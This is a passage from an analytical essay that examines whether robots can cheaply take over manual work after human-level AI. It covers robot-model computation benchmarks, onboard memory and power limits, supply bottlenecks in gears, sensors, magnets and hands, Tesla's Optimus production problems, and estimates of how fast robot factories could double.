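Spread over an hour, 10^21 FLOP is about 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Bara gives a range of 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s for tasks such as handling objects and navigating a building, citing Erdil's essay, published by Epoch AI, but the essay doesn't contain that range. Erdil estimates the computation of the whole human brain at 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s, about the power of one H100, and gives no separate figure for physical tasks. Restrepo's chapter does include the range of 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s, as an estimate for a whole human brain.

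Erdil thinks leading AI systems already use at least as much computation as the brain and far more data, so the brain's remaining advantages must lie in its algorithms. He still expects plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to keep their jobs longer than programmers. His essay supports the order in which Bara expects jobs to be automated, but not Bara's estimates of how much computation they need. With 10^16 FLOP/s per worker, the 44-year wait falls to 27 years, and with 10^14 it falls to 4.

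The figure for office work is doubtful too. Bara puts a language model's inference at 10^11 to 10^13 FLOP, which is plausible for a single token. In that case, his 10^14 FLOP per hour of office work is enough for only 10 to 1,000 tokens, at most a page or two of text. At Todd's rate of 300 tokens a minute, an hour's work is 18,000 tokens, which would take roughly 2 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Physical work would then need between 5,000 and 500,000 times as much computation as office work, compared with the note's ten million.

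### What robot models need today

Current robots offer a more direct test of whether physical work needs far more computation. Most run on a robot foundation model, a large neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements across many tasks. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts most of the leading models at 5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The largest language models have trillions of parameters.

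Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, timed 18 robot models on the Jetson AGX Thor, an Nvidia computer for robots that draws 40 to 130 watts. Each model received the same two camera images and the same instruction from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm carries out 20 actions a second. The models plan a batch of actions in each call. These are six of the results, before any special tuning:

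| Model | Parameters | Delay per call | Actions per call | Actions generated per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | 0.08 s | 30 | 391 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | 0.12 s | 16 | 134 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.7 billion | 0.25 s | 8 | 32 |
| π0.5 | 4.1 billion | 0.41 s | 50 | 123 |
| MolmoAct2-Think | 5.5 billion | 4.5 s | 10 | 2.2 |
| VLA-0 | 3.8 billion | 6.3 s | 8 | 1.3 |

Xu and colleagues tested 18 models, one of them in two versions, and only 10 of the 19 set-ups produced actions as fast as the arm used them. The number of parameters explained at most 15 percent of the variation in delay, while the number of passes through the network mattered much more. VLA-0 writes its movements as digits, one token after another, and generating its 208 tokens took 99 percent of the time. π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, starts with random movements and refines the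 whole batch in ten short passes.

Large batches keep a robot moving, but they don't make it react faster. At 20 actions a second, π0.5's 50 actions last 2.5 seconds, and the robot bases all of them on what it saw before the first. π0.5 takes about 0.4 seconds to plan a batch, which is about how long a cup takes to fall from a table to the floor. Xu and colleagues used faster software, lower-precision numbers and batches of ten actions to reduce this delay to 0.044 seconds, in which the cup would fall about a centimetre. They checked that the faster version produced similar movements, but did not measure whether it completed as many tasks.

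They also counted about 2.7 trillion operations per call for this tuned version: 0.4 trillion to process the images, 2.2 trillion in the language part of the model, and less than 0.1 trillion for the ten refining passes. Ten actions last half a second, so the arm needs two calls a second, or about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. If the model replans as often as possible, the rate is about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, one-sixteenth of the low end of Bara's range. At the H100 price used above, this higher rate costs about 15 cents an hour.

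This is roughly what a language model needs for office work. At 300 tokens a minute and 10^11 to 10^13 FLOP per token, it uses between 5 × 10^11 and 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The comparison is limited because current robot models cannot do most manual jobs, and a model that could might be much larger.

Some larger models do reach Bara's range. Nvidia's DreamZero, with 14 billion parameters, predicts a video of what will happen next and works out the robot's movements from it. Chiam and colleagues report that it needed two of Nvidia's GB200 data-centre processors, which together have roughly twenty times the computing power of a Thor, to update about seven times a second. At full speed, the two processors perform about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

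Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, calculated that π0, the predecessor of π0.5, could still plan nearly ten times a second if it grew to 81 billion parameters, about thirty times its size, and ran on one B100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 1.75 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Remembering past events also takes more computation. The original π0 considers only the present moment, and they calculated that a Thor could run it 19 times a second. If the model also had to consider the previous 1,000 moments, the rate would fall to 1.3 times a second.

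In *Enabling the Robotic Revolution*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied π0, DreamZero and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, and concluded that smooth, responsive dexterity in humanoids needs substantially more computing power and memory bandwidth than current systems provide. Some developers are making models smaller. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a robot model that runs 32 times a second on a consumer graphics card and uses less than a gigabyte of its memory.

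A robot that can do most manual work may well need 10^15 FLOP/s or several times that, which would cost a few dollars to perhaps $20 an hour at 2023 prices. These measurements are all far below the 2.8 × 10^17 in Bara's example.

### Memory, heat and batteries

A computation can be cheap in a data centre and still too much for a robot to carry out on board. The first obstacle is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. A model's parameters sit in memory, and the chip has to read them for each pass through the network. The time for one pass is therefore at least

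**the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes read ÷ bytes read per second)**

One refining pass of π0.5 on a Thor takes 7.1 billion operations and reads 322 megabytes from memory. Xu and colleagues calculate that the arithmetic alone would take about 0.02 milliseconds, while the reading takes 1.18 milliseconds at the Thor's 273 gigabytes per second. The measured time was 1.92 milliseconds. The arithmetic units were idle for almost all of that time, so doubling their number would not make this step faster.

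*End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) shows the same limit in a comparison of a Thor with Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card. The two have similar arithmetic speeds, but the card reads memory more than six times as fast. The calculated minimum delay for the same model is 108 milliseconds on the card and 340 milliseconds on the Thor.

The card also draws up to 575 watts, compared with 130 for the Thor. Robot computers use slower memory because it needs less power, and power is scarce on a humanoid. According to Chiam and colleagues, a typical battery holds about 2 kilowatt-hours, and the robot normally uses a few hundred watts. If the body draws 300 watts, adding a Thor at full power shortens the running time from 6.7 to 4.7 hours.

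A data-centre chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts. By Chiam and colleagues' figures, a humanoid's battery could run it for more than an hour, which is far short of a work shift, though they write that the battery would be empty in minutes. The chip also needs liquid cooling, since nearly all the electricity it draws turns into heat, and a humanoid has little room for the equipment.

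Some of the onboard delay comes from software rather than the chip's limits. After Xu and colleagues tuned GR00T N1.7, preparing the images and instructions took 39 percent of the time for each call. This step ran on the robot computer's CPU, in code that nobody had optimised.

### Computing away from the robot

A robot can send its camera images to a more powerful computer and receive movements back. Jiang and colleagues calculated the total delay for π0 with different connections:

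| Where the model runs | Connection | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Thor on the robot | None | 53 ms |
| B100 nearby | Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms |
| B100 nearby | 5G | 28 ms |
| B100 nearby | 4G | 73 ms |
| B100 in a data centre | Wired, fast network | 23 ms |
| B100 in a distant data centre | 4G, slow network | 273 ms |

These are best cases. A real, well-tuned system on an RTX 4090 graphics card reached 73 to 83 percent of the speed the method predicted. Even so, remote computing has a clear advantage in the table for a factory with good Wi-Fi, and none for a site with only a slow mobile connection.

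Jiang and colleagues considered splitting a model between a server and the robot, with the vision and language parts running on a B100 in the server and the part that generates movements running on the robot. The robot would then have to download the language part's intermediate results, which takes 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 milliseconds over 5G. In most cases, running everything on the robot's Thor would be quicker.

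Chiam and colleagues still expect many robots to split the work, but in a different way. A large model in the data centre plans the task and updates the plan a few times a second, while a small model on the robot controls its movements hundreds of times a second. The small model follows the latest plan until a new one arrives, so it does not have to wait for the large one. This avoids the problem that Jiang and colleagues found, if the plan is short enough to send quickly. However, the robot may be following a plan that no longer fits what is in front of it.

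Sharing a chip also lowers the cost. For a model such as π0, a server can read the parameters once and use them for many robots' requests, whereas a Thor has to read them all for one robot. DreamZero doesn't benefit from this because it is limited by arithmetic, but robots can still share a chip by taking turns. Chiam and colleagues ran it on a B300, a newer data-centre chip, and found that one chip could serve seven robots. Each response gave a robot 1.6 seconds of movement, and 99 percent of responses arrived within 1.16 seconds. If a B300 cost as much as $10 an hour, each robot's share would be about $1.40 an hour. But the test assumed a nearby server and used a simplified version of the model without checking how well it performed the tasks.

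Seven robots per chip is also about the break-even point for silicon, according to Chiam and colleagues. Above that number, sharing chips takes a smaller amount of advanced silicon than putting a Thor in each robot. For DRAM, the working memory from which a computer reads a model's parameters, the break-even point is about five.

Remote computing makes a whole fleet depend on its network. A robot that loses its connection while carrying a load still has to keep its balance and come to a safe stop, so it needs some computing power of its own. Xu and colleagues also mention privacy, since some owners, such as households, can't allow camera images to leave the building.

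## The view that robot bodies will be the scarce part

Even if computation were free, an employer would still need a robot body. McKinsey estimates that the parts for one humanoid cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000. Spread over the 20,000 hours that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a body might last, that is $1.50 to $7.50 an hour before assembly and profit, well below their limit of $25 an hour. The case for scarce bodies therefore depends less on today's prices than on whether bodies will last close to 20,000 hours and whether suppliers can make enough parts.

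### Which parts could run short

McKinsey's 2026 supply study sorts the parts of a humanoid by the risk that they will hold back production:

| Risk | Parts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Motors, power electronics, standard bearings, cameras, battery cells | Suppliers already make them in large numbers for cars, factories and consumer electronics |
| Medium | Joint position sensors, balance sensors, some control electronics | Suppliers make them in quantity, but many versions are too slow or imprecise for a robot that balances on two legs |
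| High | Strain wave gears, planetary roller screws, compact linear guides | Few suppliers can work to the required precision |
| High | Rare-earth magnets | China dominates production and controls exports |
| High | Force and touch sensors | Makers are small, calibration is slow and touch sensors have no standard design |
| High | Computing and control systems | Nobody sells a safety-certified system designed for humanoids |

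The problem in the last row differs from the others. Robot makers can buy the chips, but each has to combine them into a safe control system, which it can then copy into every robot. Gears and force sensors limit the number of robots more directly, because every extra robot needs another set.

McKinsey advises industrial companies and urges them in the study to invest in humanoid parts, so its ratings need some outside support. The ratings are also judgements rather than measurements. For example, McKinsey calls the lead times for roller screws long without giving a figure. Fraunhofer IPA's research and Tesla's experience both support the concern about hands and the service life of gears. Less independent evidence supports the ratings for roller screws and force sensors.

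### Gears and screws

A strain wave gear is a compact reducer in which an oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible steel cup. The cup has teeth on its outside, and the plug presses them into a rigid toothed ring at two opposite points. The ring has two more teeth than the cup, so each full turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth. With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint. Designers like these gears because they are light and have almost no play between the teeth.

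The cup is the difficult part to make. Its wall is usually less than a millimetre thick and bends twice for every turn of the motor. If the motor averages 1,000 turns a minute, the wall bends 2.4 billion times in 20,000 hours, and a small flaw in the steel can grow into a crack. Manufacturers have to machine the cup from high-grade steel, harden it, cut its fine teeth and measure the result very precisely. McKinsey says that new capacity needs dedicated tools and measuring equipment, and that customers then test the gears for a long time before trusting them. McKinsey's short list of suppliers includes Harmonic Drive of Japan and Leaderdrive of China.

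Other reducers are easier to make. In a planetary gear, a central gear turns several others around it inside a toothed ring. Cordless drills and automatic car gearboxes contain planetary gears, so many factories know how to produce them. But one set usually reduces the motor's speed by a factor of only three to ten, so a robot joint may need two or three sets in a row. In a cycloidal gear, an off-centre shaft pushes a disc with a wavy edge around a ring of pins. Many waves share the load, which helps the gear survive knocks. McKinsey considers cycloidal gears easier to produce in quantity than strain wave gears.

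Some humanoids also move their larger joints with screws that push or pull a rod. A planetary roller screw has a ring of threaded rollers between the screw and its nut. The rollers touch the threads in many places, so a small roller screw can carry more than an ordinary ball screw, which carries its load on a row of steel balls. But the load spreads evenly only if all the threads match closely, and grinding hardened steel that accurately takes a long time. Makers of machine tools buy ball screws in large numbers, whereas roller screws have a small market and few suppliers. McKinsey rates the risk of a shortage as even more acute for roller screws than for strain wave gears.

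The reply is that makers of car parts already have most of the machine tools, furnaces, measuring equipment and skilled staff this work requires, and that none of the work requires the clean rooms of a chip factory. According to McKinsey, one large car and industrial supplier went from no humanoid business to being a key supplier of actuators in under two years. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that in September 2026 Tesla certified three Chinese suppliers, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, to mass-produce parts for its humanoid, Optimus. All three are established makers of car parts.

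This reply works well for planetary and cycloidal gears but less well for strain wave gears and roller screws, because new suppliers of those parts have to learn the process and then prove that their parts last. Robot makers can also avoid roller screws by using rotary joints, as many already do. But signing a partnership doesn't create much capacity by itself. The large supplier that McKinsey describes expects at most 10 percent of its 2035 sales to come from humanoids and other new businesses.

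But suppliers are investing slowly largely because designs keep changing and robot makers can't promise them several years of large orders. If AI could suddenly do most manual jobs, robot makers could make that promise, and much of McKinsey's explanation for the slow investment would no longer apply. Suppliers would still need time to install machines and test parts, but they would have a strong reason to start.

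### Force and touch sensors

A robot that fits a plug into a socket needs to feel how hard it is pushing and in which direction. Many robots do this with a six-axis force/torque sensor in the wrist, which is a block of metal with thin arms that bend slightly under load. Small strips on the arms, called strain gauges, change their electrical resistance as they bend. The sensor turns the readings into forces with this equation:

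**F = C × V**

V is a list of six gauge readings, and F is a list of three forces and three turning forces. C is a grid of 36 numbers that converts V into F. Each sensor needs its own grid, because small differences in the metal and the position of the gauges change the readings. The manufacturer finds the 36 numbers by applying known loads from many directions and recording the gauge readings.

McKinsey reports that this calibration involves little automation and that only a few suppliers have the equipment. The car and consumer electronics industries offer little help because they don't buy many of these sensors. Touch sensors for fingers are less developed. Many of the leading ones come from start-ups and research groups, and robot makers haven't settled on a common design.

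A machine could apply the test loads as well as a technician, so higher demand would probably bring more automation. Robots can also do without some of these sensors by estimating force from the current in their motors, since a motor's turning force rises with its current. This works best with planetary gears that slow the motor only a little. In a gear with a large reduction, friction can make a light touch undetectable. Motor current may be good enough for lifting boxes but too crude for fitting small connectors.

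### Magnets and China's export controls

The strongest small motors use magnets made of iron, boron and neodymium, a rare-earth metal. A chemical plant first separates the rare earths from one another, which takes many steps because they behave almost identically. The magnet maker then grinds the alloy to a fine powder, presses it in a magnetic field to line up the grains, and bakes it into a solid block. Makers often add dysprosium or terbium, two scarcer rare earths, to keep the magnet strong when the motor gets hot.

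China controls about 69 percent of the world's rare-earth mining and 90 percent of magnet processing and refining, according to McKinsey. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. That October it announced much wider rules, then suspended them for a year. In September 2026 a column in DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, described China as tightening its rare-earth controls. McKinsey notes that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has blamed magnet supply for problems producing Optimus.

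China also has an advantage in making other parts, because humanoids and electric cars use similar motors, bearings and power electronics. Its suppliers can spread the cost of factories and tools over both industries. A robot maker elsewhere can avoid Chinese parts, but at a higher price.

About three tenths of rare-earth mining already takes place outside China, and companies can open more mines there. Processing is the tighter limit, since only a tenth of it happens outside China and new plants take years to build. Engineers can also use less dysprosium by keeping the motor cooler, or they can replace rare-earth magnets with ferrite, a cheap ceramic. A ferrite magnet's field is only about a third as strong, so the motor has to be larger and heavier to do the same job. A factory robot on wheels could carry that extra weight more easily than a humanoid could in its arms.

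Export controls don't stop companies in China from buying Chinese magnets, so the controls could strongly influence which countries build humanoids without greatly reducing the number built worldwide. American and European employers could still find robots scarce, particularly if governments also restricted trade in finished robots.

### Why hands are the hardest part

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* uses figures from the newsletter Construction Physics to compare human and robot hands. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kilograms, and the Shadow hand, which its maker calls the world's most advanced five-fingered robot hand, can carry 4. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while the two robot hands compared on touch had 17 and 94 sensors. Some industrial grippers are much stronger than any person,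 but their designs leave out most of the hand's movements to achieve this.

Halving every dimension of a motor cuts its turning force by a factor of eight or more, while a robot finger still needs the same force to hold a hammer. Designers can make up the difference with faster motors and more gearing, but this adds tiny gears that wear and friction that makes contact harder to sense. Running more current through the motor also increases its force, but makes it hot.

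Designers can arrange the motors in two main ways. They can put small motors in the fingers and palm, close to the joints they move, or larger ones in the forearm that pull the fingers with cables, much as a person's forearm muscles pull on tendons. Putting the motors in the forearm keeps the hand light, but the cables stretch and rub against their guides, and the robot has to correct for the slack.

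The surface of the hand is also a problem. In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026), Musk explains that fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear. Unlike human skin, a robot's covering doesn't repair itself, so the owner has to pay for a new one. Touch sensors near the surface wear out along with the covering.

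### Tesla's attempt to mass-produce hands

Tesla's difficulties are informative because it has far more manufacturing experience than most humanoid companies. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* (September 2026) reported that Tesla had raised Optimus production roughly tenfold in recent months but still couldn't make the robots reliably at scale. TradingPedia's *Optimus Scale-Up Slows as Robotic Hands Limit Output* (2026), which relays the report, says output rose from several dozen a week in the second quarter to several hundred. Tesla was aiming for 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

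Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată*, another account of the same report, says the current version's hand and forearm contain more than 100 screws and other small parts. Workers still do much of the assembly by hand. The automated equipment doesn't always align the parts correctly, so more robots need repairs after they leave the line. Some touch sensors have also failed. Tesla is developing a replaceable "sensing glove" for the next version, which would let it change the sensors without replacing the whole hand.

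So many small parts cause trouble because each assembly step can fail. If assembling one hand takes 100 steps and each succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, about 90 percent of hands will come out right (0.999^100), and 82 percent of robots will have two good hands. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, 13 percent of robots will have two good hands.

These accounts of the factory all rely on The Information's unnamed sources, but Tesla has since confirmed the main point. Lambert reports that on Tesla's earnings call of 21 October 2026, an Optimus engineer called the hand one of the hardest pieces of hardware and said custom gears still raised reliability concerns. Musk agreed that the hand was the main issue. He expected to start delivering robots to other companies around the end of 2027, and said it would take at least a year to reach the long-term target of 20,000 a week. 易 (2026),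 in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, adds that most of the other mechanical and electrical design has largely settled. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk said the slowest part of the supply chain would determine output.

Tesla also told shareholders that its manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product, according to Teslarati. This is consistent with the other reports, because a hand can pass every test at the factory and still wear out too soon. TradingPedia reports that Tesla plans to lease its first robots rather than sell them, partly so it can take them back for mechanical improvements.

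The problem may not be unique to Tesla. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that much of the humanoid industry is still losing money, while profits are concentrated among suppliers of dexterous hands. We would expect this if good hands were scarce, but it doesn't show how long the shortage will last.

### How wear and idle time raise the hourly cost

Musk said Tesla had to make sure that Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use. He gave no measured lifetime, so the month is only a useful test case. Take the invented $40,000 robot from the earlier example, and suppose that $6,000 of its price pays for a pair of hands. The rest of the body lasts 20,000 hours, the robot works at half a person's speed, and its other hourly costs stay the same. Changing only the life of the hands gives these results:

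| How long a pair of hands lasts | Hands, per hour | Total per hour of running | Per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 hours | $0.30 | $4.00 | $8.00 |
| 2,000 hours | $3.00 | $6.70 | $13.40 |
| 720 hours (a month, day and night) | $8.33 | $12.03 | $24.07 |
| 170 hours (a month of single shifts) | $35.29 | $38.99 | $77.99 |

The hands make up 15 percent of the purchase price, but in the last row they account for about nine tenths of the hourly cost. They have to last about 680 hours to keep the total below $25 an hour. The table leaves out the technician's wages and the work lost during each replacement, so the hands would actually have to last longer than that. If the whole robot wore out after 720 hours, the cost would be about $115 an hour.

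A robot can be unreliable even if each of its joints lasts a long time. McKinsey counts 28 actuators in Optimus's body and 50 in its hands. If each fails at random once every 20,000 hours on average, one of the 78 will fail about every 256 hours, or every 11 days of continuous work. Some failures would matter little, since a robot with one stiff finger can still carry a box. But for the robot to average 2,000 hours between actuator failures, each actuator would need to average about 156,000 hours.

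Idle time costs the owner little if the robot wears out after a fixed number of working hours, but if a better model makes it obsolete after three years, every idle hour is lost. The $40,000 robot would complete about 20,000 hours in three years if it worked 75 percent of the time, and it would cost $8 per human-equivalent hour, as before. If it worked 25 percent of the time, its body would cost $6.09 an hour and the total would be about $16.

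Charging causes some of this idle time. A robot that works for three hours on a battery and then charges for an hour and a half is available two thirds of the time. Swapping the battery would reduce the break to a few minutes, but would require buying spare batteries. Batteries also wear out. At the low end of McKinsey's estimates, a battery costs about $1,500, so if it lasts for 1,000 charges, each giving three hours of work, it adds 50 cents to each hour of running. At that cost, battery wear is a much smaller problem than hands that last a month.

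### Could AI develop better hardware quickly?

Inference Magazine argues that very capable AI would speed up hardware research but couldn't do all of it in simulation. In one of its examples, a computer can suggest the layout of an artificial skin with touch sensors, but engineers still need to see whether the material survives a month of hard use. ARIA, a British research funding agency, supports three projects on touch sensing, several on artificial muscles and three that aim to reduce the number of gearboxes in a robot. Many of these projects need new materials, and an AI would have to learn from experiments how those materials behave.

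Testing for long life is especially slow. A 20,000-hour test takes about 2.3 years, even if it runs day and night. Engineers shorten such tests by overloading the part. By a standard rule, the life of a ball bearing falls with the cube of its load, so doubling the load should cut the test to about 2,500 hours, or three and a half months. But overloading mainly reveals failures caused by load, and it may miss slower ones, such as rubber becoming brittle or dust getting into a joint.

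This is a good argument against perfect robots appearing within weeks of human-level AI, but a weaker one for a delay of decades. AI could design and test many versions of a hand at once, and a few rounds of testing at three or four months each would take a year or two. Tesla's misaligned screws and failing sensors are also fairly ordinary manufacturing problems, which manufacturers usually solve without waiting for new materials.

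### How much work needs a humanlike hand?

A robot can lift a crate or load a machine with a two-fingered gripper, which can use a single motor and has far fewer small parts to assemble and wear out than a five-fingered hand. If Tesla replaced Optimus's hands with such grippers, the robot would have 30 actuators instead of 78. On the assumptions above, an actuator would then fail about every 670 hours instead of every 256 hours.

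Inference Magazine accepts that existing hardware could do some useful work with better software, but not all the work people do. A reader replied that a sufficiently capable AI could operate the robots people already control remotely. Humans learn to use these machines in hours, and the reader remembered a video, perhaps ten years old, of one tidying a house and folding sheets. A remembered video is weak evidence of speed or reliability, but it suggests that crude hands can do more than current robots manage by themselves. How much more depends on whether skill can make up for poor hardware.

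Grippers could therefore relieve the shortage of hands for many jobs, especially in warehouses and on production lines that employers can rearrange to suit the robot. They help much less in jobs such as electrical repair or nursing, where the objects vary and the employer can't redesign them. The robot's arms and legs would also still need the same gears and magnets.

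## The view that cheap robots follow soon after human-level AI

If AI could do most manual jobs, demand for humanoids would be enormous, and robots could help build more robots. Three estimates start from this idea. Todd calculates how far the price of mass-produced robots could fall and how many the world's car factories could make. Forethought estimates how quickly robots and factories could reproduce themselves. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses official data on American industry to estimate how quickly a whole economy could reproduce itself.

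### Cheap robots from converted car factories

Todd starts with a price of $100,000 per humanoid and production of about 10,000 a year. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production, meaning the total made so far, doubles. Todd assumes 20 percent, as for solar panels, from a range of 5 to 40 percent in other industries. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, so the price becomes

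**$100,000 × 0.8^10 ≈ $10,700**

Todd rounds this to $10,000, which gives his hardware cost of $0.40 an hour when spread over three years of round-the-clock work. The argument doesn't depend on an exact learning rate. At 5 percent, the robot would still cost about $60,000 after ten doublings, but the hardware would cost only $2.28 an hour if it does last three years. Todd thinks the price could eventually fall to $2,000. He gets $1,000 from the fact that a humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car, then doubles it to allow for the parts that make fine movements.

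Todd expects algorithmic efficiency to triple each year, which would cut his figure for computation from $10 an hour to $1.11 after two years and about one cent after six.

At these prices he expects demand for around a billion robots a year. He estimates how many the car industry could make from the mass of its products:

**90 million cars × 1,500 kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year**

The factor of 0.5 comes from assuming that factories lose half their capacity in the conversion. Todd thinks they might finish converting in under five years, since carmakers switched to planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War. Without the car factories, robot production would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 to a billion if it doubled every year. He guesses that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) could make this 2 to 10 times faster, cutting it to between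 two and nine years.

The weak point is using mass to convert car production into robot production. On that basis, a factory would have to make about nine robots in place of each car, which would take more than 700 actuators if each robot had as many as Tesla's Optimus. Cars contain dozens of small electric motors, but few of those need a precise gearbox or position sensor. Car factories could probably supply plenty of frames, wiring and batteries but still have to wait for actuators.

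### Objections from manufacturing

A commenter on Todd's essay expected the scale-up to take 20 years. The commenter argued that the factory is rarely the limit, because a plant stops as soon as one part runs out. A large car plant such as Volkswagen's in Wolfsburg depends on several layers of suppliers spread over a region, so converting the plant achieves little unless the suppliers convert too.

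The reader also thought cars were the wrong comparison, because car assembly tolerates small errors, whereas a humanoid has many joints that have to move precisely. The closest products the reader could think of were surgical robots and the chambers of chip-making machines, which cost about $3 million and are built largely by hand. Every finished humanoid would also need a running-in period and whole-body calibration.

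The point about suppliers is the most convincing, and Tesla's trouble with hands and custom gears supports it. The $3 million comparison is weaker because those machines sell in small numbers. According to Binder, the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500. Calibration looks manageable. If each robot spent an hour on a test stand, a billion robots a year would need about 114,000 stands running day and night. The reader gave no calculation for the 20-year figure, though it is close to the 17 years Todd gets without car factories or help from AI.

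### Factories that build more factories

Davidson and Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, use the term "industrial explosion" for a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect AI to take over office work first, because physical tasks are more varied and there is much less data on how people do them. For a while, people would do the manual work, directed by AI.

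In this first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could advise them as they worked. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output per worker would double if average workers became as good as the best, and triple again if every firm were as well run as the top firms. Former office workers moving into manual jobs would also double output. Together these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to about 10.

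This is probably too high. Twice as many workers can't make twice as many goods without more machines and materials, unless much of the equipment was idle. The best firms also owe part of their lead to things that AI can't copy. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's technical series accompanying his essay, reports that a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets about 50 percent more output from its inputs than the average plant. It attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to management and other differences that AI could remove. On those figures, better-run plants would add something like 17 percent to output, far short of tripling it.

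In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers. Different machines in many factories would make parts for one another, and together they could produce every machine in the system, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots become easier to make, and thinks that very small machines might eventually double in number within days or weeks, as fruit flies can. That last stage doesn't affect what a humanoid will cost in the first few years.

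### Two estimates of the doubling time

Forethought estimates the doubling time, meaning how long the stock of robots and factories takes to double, in two ways. The first compares a factory's capital, its buildings and machines, with the value it adds in a year:

**doubling time = value of capital ÷ value added per year**

Value added is what the products sell for, minus the cost of the materials and services used to make them. Forethought gives US manufacturing's value added in 2022 as $2.6 billion and its capital as $5.4 billion, which implies a doubling time of about two years. Both figures should be in trillions. The table *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* in the Economic Report of the President (2025) puts the value added at $2,684.5 billion. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a copy of government data on capital, lists $880 billion for agriculture alone, so $5.4 billion for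 manufacturing can't be right. The error doesn't change the doubling time, because it affects both figures equally.

Forethought reduces the two-year doubling time to one year or less, mainly because AI might make factories two to four times as productive. Two years may also be too long because new factories can start producing before the original ones have doubled. With this compounding, capital that adds half its own value each year doubles in about 1.4 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.5).

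But a lot of manufacturing output is food, medicine and other products that can't become part of a factory. The $5.4 trillion also leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturers depend on. For both reasons, the estimate is too fast.

The second method is to calculate how long a robot takes to earn what it cost to make. Forethought's $100,000 robot does $240,000 of work a year, so it takes five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same price and estimates six months, assuming that a robot works about five times as many hours as an employee.

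Forethought considers a doubling time of five months unrealistic. A robot's current price includes only a small share of its factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of factories has to double every year, a single year's robot production has to cover the cost of the new factories, and this part of a robot's cost rises tenfold. Building a factory in weeks would also cost much more than building it in a year or two. These corrections raise the estimate to one to two years. Forethought then lowers it to about a year, assuming that half the cost of making a robot is the pay of engineers, managers and other office staff whom AI could replace.

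Forethought's main text gives a doubling time of around a year, but the final estimate in its appendix is "a few years, rather than months or decades". The slower figure is easier to defend because the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and even solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled only about every two years when demand was strong.

### How an input-output table gives a growth rate

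Binder uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, because a factory's own accounts don't show whether its suppliers can keep up. For car making, for example, the tables give the dollars of steel, electricity and plastic that go into each dollar's worth of cars. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and machines. The most recent detailed American tables are for 2017 and cover 402 industries.

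In the late 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann published a way to find the fastest growth such an economy can sustain. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains that this is the highest rate at which the output of every good keeps ahead of the amount that production uses.

Suppose an economy has 100 machines and 100 tonnes of steel, and nothing wears out. In a year, one machine can either make three tonnes of steel or turn two tonnes of steel into a new machine. If 50 machines make steel and the other 50 use the original 100 tonnes to build new machines, the year ends with 150 tonnes of steel and 150 machines. Repeating this even split every year makes the economy grow by 50 percent a year. If more than half the machines built new ones, steel would run short, and if fewer than half did, the number of machines would grow more slowly.

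The full calculation works the same way:

**x = A × x + D × x + g × B × x**

Here x is a list of every industry's output, and g is the growth rate. A is the table of materials used per dollar of output, D is the equipment needed to replace what wears out, and B is the stock of equipment each industry needs. If the economy reinvests everything, all the industries can grow in step at only one rate, which is the maximum value of g.

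*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this to 398 of the industries and adds two more, for robots and computing. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees because it works around the clock. For computation he uses 10^15 FLOP/s per worker, Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in years, and each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

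| What the calculation includes | Factories used as they are now | Factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Harder mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

### How well the yearly doubling holds up

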